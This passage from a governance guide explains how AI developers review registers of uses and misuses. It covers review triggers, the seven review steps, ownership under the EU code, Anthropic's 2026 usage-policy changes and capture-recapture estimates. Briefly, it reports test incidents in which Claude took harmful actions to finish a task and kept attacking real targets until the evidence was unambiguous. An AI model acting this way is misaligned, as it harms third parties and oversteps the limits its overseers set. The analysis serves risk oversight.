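Measure 7.6 does not define how large a change must be to count as material. The word applies to changes in the model and in its use, but not to serious incidents or near misses. Measure 1.3 sets a higher threshold for reviewing the whole safety framework. Its example is an incident *likely to indicate* that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable. A signatory could reasonably conclude that an incident calls for a new Model Report but not for a review of its framework. It could also argue that an incident did not undermine the justification in the Model Report, since the five grounds are only examples of what might do so.

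Anthropic's two accounts of its incidents show how much depends on the first classification. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it said. It now found biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers edited the record of the most serious incident to make it clearer the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

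The two accounts call for different reviews of the register. If the fault lay in the test environment, the developer can repair the environment and correct one entry. If the model behaves recklessly when it is stuck, the developer has to recheck every entry in which the model acts on its own, including the chatbot's email connection. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts blame missing basic controls. These views are compatible, since these safeguards would have stopped a reckless model too, but they would not have made it less reckless.

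Anthropic says its first account was overconfident partly because it wanted to publish quickly. A developer can still work quickly if it labels its first classification as provisional and sets a date for revising it.

The people who decide whether something is material often have a reason to say no, because a yes can mean weeks of assessment and a delayed launch, as OpenAI's two-week pause in training shows. If they wrongly say no, the harm may fall on strangers months later. Staff can also dismiss a warning in good faith. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

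It helps to involve someone who isn't responsible for the product in deciding whether a change is material. One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 of the code is to give the job of supporting and monitoring risk management to a senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. In the chatbot's register, the product manager for business accounts owns the customer-service entry. That manager knows the most about how the retailer's staff use the chatbot, but shouldn't decide alone whether the staff's new habit of asking about refunds is material.

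A reorganisation can also leave a trigger without its separate owner. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is correct, a developer should check after any reorganisation that every trigger still has an owner.

OpenAI's new process for disclosing incidents of model misbehaviour lets any employee flag a case. Employees who are overruled can take the case to senior leadership, though senior leaders also want products to launch. A developer could use the same arrangement for disputes about its register.

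The team should also record every decision *not* to hold a review, including the signal, the reason and who made the decision. If the chatbot's triggers fire 40 times in a year and the team dismisses all 40, the triggers may be too sensitive, or the team may be too reluctant to hold reviews. To check, somebody from outside the product group could reinvestigate ten of the dismissals, chosen at random. If three of them turn out to be real problems, the team should not raise the threshold.

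## How a review is carried out and checked

Once somebody has decided to hold a review, the team still has to find out what is wrong with its register. Suppose the letter-writing chatbot's team sets aside three weeks for this in September 2027. It could spend them rereading 80 entries and changing the dates, but it would learn very little. A full review has seven steps:

1. The team sets the scope, meaning the models, products and groups of users it will cover. Version 3 of the model belongs in the scope as long as the retailer uses it, and so do the company's own testers.
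2. It collects what has changed since the last version of the register, such as new tools, test results, complaints, unlisted uses and incidents at other companies.
3. Several people write fresh lists of uses and misuses, each working alone and without seeing the old register.
4. The team compares the fresh lists with the register and with each other.
5. The owner of each entry rechecks its fields and corrects those that no longer hold.
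6. The team decides whether each new or corrected entry needs a different usage rule, test or safeguard.
7. It records what changed, why, and on what date.

Teams will be most tempted to skip the third step, because they already have a list. But reading the old list steers people towards similar cases. Someone who has just read "fraudulent bank messages" will easily think of fake messages from tax offices and parcel companies, and less easily of a landlord who asks the chatbot for plausible reasons to keep tenants' deposits.

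A case that appears only on the fresh lists is either new or one the team missed before. It is harder to judge a case that appears only in the old register, because the people making the fresh lists may have forgotten it. The team should delete such an entry only if it can say what has made the use impossible or harmless.

For the last step, the team can use the changelog format that the EU code (Samwald and colleagues) requires for Model Reports and safety frameworks, which includes a version number and a date. The entries below are invented.

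| Version 6, 24 September 2027 | Change | Reason and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for services nobody ordered | Stricter limit on new accounts | The 12 known accounts each sent about 20 emails a day, too few for the old monitor to notice |
| Drafting customer-service replies | Split in two; choosing who gets a refund is now a separate entry | The retailer reported that its staff had begun to ask for this |
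| Excuses for keeping tenants' deposits | Added | Two of five fresh lists included it; no reports yet |
| Talking about a bereavement | None | The team interviewed a charity again and reran the crisis test on the current model |

The last row shows what somebody checked before leaving the entry unchanged. Without it, a later reader couldn't tell whether the entry had been confirmed or neglected.

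### Partial and full reviews

In a partial review, the team rechecks the entries affected by a known change without listing use and misuse cases from scratch. This is enough when the team can name those entries in advance and explain why the change doesn't affect the others. For example, if fraudsters find a way around a limit on new accounts, the team can recheck only the entries that rely on that limit.

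A full review is necessary when a change, such as a new model, could affect entries that nobody can identify yet. It is also necessary when someone discovers a misuse that was possible all along, because this suggests that the last search was poor and may have missed other cases.

METR's example safety framework, a template based mainly on the EU code, makes a similar distinction for systemic risks. A company that adopted it would run a full assessment after any material change in the model or in the assumptions behind accepting the model's risks. METR does not present the template as a recommendation, and it leaves companies to justify their own trigger points.

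Some changes need a more thorough review than they first appear to. When a software firm builds the chatbot into the booking systems of 300 clinics, patients become a new group of users, and some will describe their symptoms to it. The team could miss this if it rechecks only the entries for invented dates and leaked medical details. It could instead limit the review to the clinics and still carry out all seven steps, including getting new lists from people who know how clinics work.

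### How Anthropic revised its usage policy

Companies rarely publish their registers, but they do publish usage policies, which list what users may not do or may do only under certain conditions. These restrictions are one kind of decision a register leads to. Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the revision to customer feedback, misuse the company had observed over the previous year, and the models' growing ability to work longer and more independently. It describes most of the changes as clarifications. The table combines these reasons with details from Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) and adds questions that comparing the texts can't answer.

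| Change | Reason given | What outsiders can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| A new section on deceptive campaigns and fake accounts | State media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude for them; the existing bans were scattered across four sections | Whether the scattered rules had made any campaign harder to stop |
| The weapons ban expressly covers software, such as targeting and fire control | Observed misuse in weapons development | Whether anybody had exploited the old wording |
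| Operators must be able to stop machines that could injure people | Claude can now take physical actions autonomously | Whether an accident or near miss had occurred |
| The general ban on personalised voter targeting is gone | A narrower focus for the elections section | Whether Anthropic now thinks the risk is smaller, or thinks the ban was too broad |

Some of these changes go beyond clarification. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new text with the previous one and found that Anthropic may now act when it *suspects* a violation, whereas the old policy referred to learning of one. Anthropic also removed automatically generated content for publication, such as news articles, from the list of high-risk uses, which had required human review and disclosure.

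Anthropic changed its rules on politics in stages. It once banned all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed this ban because users had complained that it also prevented policy research, civic education and political writing, but kept a ban on voter and campaign targeting. Less than 14 months later, Anthropic announced a policy without the general targeting ban. A register should keep its entry for voter targeting through both revisions, because a developer that permits a use still needs to know how it could go wrong.

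The dates of these policies are also weak evidence of how often they are reviewed. Anthropic says it updates the policy each year. Rijo lists five versions, which took effect in September 2023, June 2024 (two versions), September 2025 and November 2026. The last two gaps were 446 and 423 days, both longer than the year that Barrett and colleagues suggest for a register. But Anthropic may have reviewed its rules in between without changing them, in which case there would be no new version for outsiders to find.

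A company may act against misuse well before it revises its policy. Anthropic was shutting down the operations that prompted the 2026 changes from December 2025, almost a year before the new wording took effect, and it says the old policy already prohibited the fake-account networks.

### Who owns, challenges and approves it

Measure 8.1 of the EU code divides responsibility for systemic risks into four parts. The third column applies them to the chatbot's register, which the measure doesn't cover.

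| Responsibility | Who can hold it under the code | Part in the chatbot's review |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Collect evidence, revise entries and carry out the decisions |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor products | Organise the fresh lists, challenge the revisions and approve the result |
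| Assurance | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Recheck a sample of entries and report to the board |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Settle disputes and order a new review if the audit goes badly |

The code gives ownership to the people whose products create the risk, which makes sense because they can change the product. But they shouldn't approve their own work, so the risk executive should be the approver for the chatbot. If the head of product thinks the new refund entry is unnecessary and the risk executive disagrees, both can put their case to the committee, and the changelog should record which of them the committee agreed with and why.

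The code allows simpler arrangements for small companies. A single board member can oversee the work, and the rule for their executives omits the requirement to separate risk from product development. A firm of 30 people may have no one to spare to challenge the register, so it could ask a customer or an outside adviser to do so once a year.

METR's template follows the same division, from oversight to assurance, and adds commitments on resources and incident response. Resources, which are easy to overlook, include staff, money, information and computing power under Measure 8.2. Without information and computing power, a risk executive could check an entry's wording but couldn't look at usage data or rerun a test.

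### What only downstream developers can do

Some decisions in the register depend on people outside the company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review Claude's recommendations in areas such as law, medicine, credit and employment before anyone receives them as advice or acts on them. It also requires that the people affected be told that AI was involved. Anthropic can require both steps but can't carry them out itself.

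Suppose a housing charity builds a service for tenants on the letter-writing model. One of its advisers can check the legal deadline given in a letter and correct any mistake before the tenant sends it. The model's developer doesn't know the tenant, may not see the letter, and probably employs nobody who knows that city's housing law.

The division is even clearer for physical equipment. Under the same policy, a machine that could hurt someone must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or from a controller that works independently of the model. The model's developer can't intervene once the connection fails, so the operator has to build in these protections beforehand.

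Cornelißen points out that companies running AI agents are also responsible for what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. A downstream developer therefore needs its own register, limited to its own product, and should review it when the supplier changes the model or the rules. It can also report what goes wrong. Measure 9.1 of the EU code requires signatories to tell downstream companies and users about direct reporting channels and to make it easier for them to report serious incidents.

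The charity, for its part, can't retrain the model, and if a fraudster copies its service under another name and with a different account, only the developer is likely to notice.

### Checking the old list against what happened

A team can test its last review by calculating what share of the misuses observed since then were already in the register. It should use the dated copy of the register from that review, because later additions would inflate the share.

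In an invented example, the chatbot's team has observed 50 kinds of misuse since its last full review, and 38 of them (76%) were on its list. But the team found 30 of the 50 with classifiers it had trained to detect listed misuses, so those 30 were bound to be on the list. Of the 20 found through complaints, clustering or outside reports, only eight (40%) were listed. The 40% score is a much better guide to how well the team foresaw misuse.

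The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a match, such as whether an entry for "fraudulent messages" covers false invoices. Under a strict rule, an entry would count only if it had led to a safeguard that could have worked against the new case. The invoices would then not count as a match, since the existing monitor would have missed them. Reporting both a broad and a strict score would show how much the result depends on the wording.

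Published threat reports can't supply this figure for real companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so any share calculated from them would probably be too low.

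Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) illustrates the matching problem. It reports that Anthropic described "new categories of threat actors", including people who develop software for missiles, armed drones and other conventional weapons. A register with an entry for "weapons" would pass a broad test on this case, but it would fail a strict one if the only safeguard looked for questions about explosives.

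Kinds of misuse differ greatly in the harm they do. A team that listed 49 of 50 kinds might still have missed the one that cost people their savings, so it should report the share of known losses its list covers as well as the share of kinds.

### Estimating what everybody missed

A look back at past misuse can find only the cases somebody has noticed. Capture-recapture, a method from biology, gives a rough estimate of how many cases nobody has listed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of all the fish in the lake were caught the first time.

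Suppose two teams independently list misuses of the chatbot. Team A lists 40 and team B lists 30, with 20 cases in common. Team B has found half of team A's cases. If it has also found half of all the cases there are, then its 30 cases are half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different cases between them (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten are on neither.

This calculation assumes that every case is equally easy to find, but some misuses are obvious and others obscure. The next table shows an invented population of 100 misuses that would produce the same lists. The overlaps are averages, which is why they aren't whole numbers.

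| | Actual total | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misuses | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Obscure misuses | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| All misuses | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The formula still gives 60, but the real total is 100, so the teams have missed 50 cases, not 10. Almost all of the overlap comes from the obvious misuses, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

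Shared assumptions have the same effect. If both teams start from the same catalogue of attacks, they may have 25 cases in common instead of 20. The estimated total then drops to 48, so only three cases seem to be missing, even though the teams have found fewer different cases (45 instead of 50). Two teams that both think of the chatbot as an office tool could agree almost perfectly and both miss the widower.

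An estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of security staff and the other of sales staff, they may have only five cases in common, and the formula would give a total of 240. Chance also affects the estimate. An overlap of 17 would give a total of 71, and an overlap of 23 would give 52.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low, which suggests that two teams may be too few. *A comprehensive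 evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* also found that accuracy depended heavily on the number of inspectors, although some versions did better than others under many conditions.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) attributes the low estimates to software inspections not fully meeting the method's assumptions. It proposes a correction based on past experience, which improved the estimates in its experiment. The chatbot's team could make a similar correction. If the last review estimated ten missing misuses, and the team later found 25 that had been possible at the time, it could multiply its next estimate by 2.5. One earlier review is little evidence to base a correction on, but using it is better than assuming the formula is right.

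Misuses are also harder to count than faults. A software document contains a certain number of faults, and testing will eventually reveal many of them. The number of misuses depends on how each team groups them, so the teams need to agree on the level of detail before they start.

The chatbot's team should therefore ask at least four people to make separate lists, preferably people with different jobs and sources, and treat the estimate as a minimum. If most cases appear on only one list, there are probably many more that nobody thought of. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but the team shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

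### Copying last year's list

The easiest way to finish a review on time is to copy the old register and change the date, and the two numerical checks may both miss this. A copied list may still score well against familiar crimes. If the people who are supposed to write new lists from scratch have the old one open, their lists will overlap almost completely and the estimated number of missing cases will fall towards zero.

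An auditor can check for copying by measuring the share of entries in which only the date has changed. Some entries legitimately stay the same, so the auditor could pick ten of the unchanged entries and ask each owner what new evidence they looked at. An owner who reran a test can quickly show the result. A company can also compare the text of successive versions of its register, as Rao and colleagues did with the risk sections on Hugging Face.

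The fresh lists are a second clue. If a register has 80 entries, it would be surprising for five people working alone to reproduce them all in similar words and add nothing.

Owners can reuse an accurate description of bank fraud from the last review, but carrying over the conclusion without checking it is harmful. A team could let owners copy the description but clear the evidence and decision fields at the start of every full review, so that somebody has to fill them in again.

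### What outsiders can check

Barrett and colleagues tested their guidance by applying it to foundation models that companies had already released. This retrospective test was originally part of the Berkeley profile. For version 1.1, they tested the guidance on newer models and published the test as a separate document.

Testing the guidance on a real model can show whether people can apply it and where its instructions are unclear. Showing that it helps developers find more misuses would require comparing lists of misuses made with and without it, before anyone knew how people would misuse the model. People outside a company also have trouble telling whether it skipped a step or took the step but never published it.

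The same difficulty affects outside assessments of companies' promises. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared eight companies' written policies with the EU code in November 2025. It found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Of the five companies with one, Meta and xAI did not mention an internal or external audit function, while OpenAI and Anthropic provided for audits, mainly of security. Google DeepMind promised to update its framework at least once a year.

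Some of these frameworks have changed since then, and none of them is a register of uses and misuses. The comparison also covers written policies, so it is evidence of what companies promised, not of whether they held the reviews. To check that, an auditor would need to see the dated versions, the evidence behind a sample of entries and the decisions not to act. Under Measure 10.1 of the code, signatories must keep track of key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to keep them in one place.

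Publishing more would help, up to a point. Barrett and colleagues recommend sharing much of the documentation in public material such as system cards, but leaving out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see those details. The chatbot's developer could publish its categories of misuse, the date of its last full review and its look-back scores. It should keep the limit of 3,000 messages a night private, because otherwise fraudsters will stay just below it.

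A public policy may also not apply to every customer in the same way. Anthropic's policy lets the company agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. It also lets verified customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Both arrangements may be reasonable, but readers of the public policy alone can't tell which uses they permit or when they were last reviewed.
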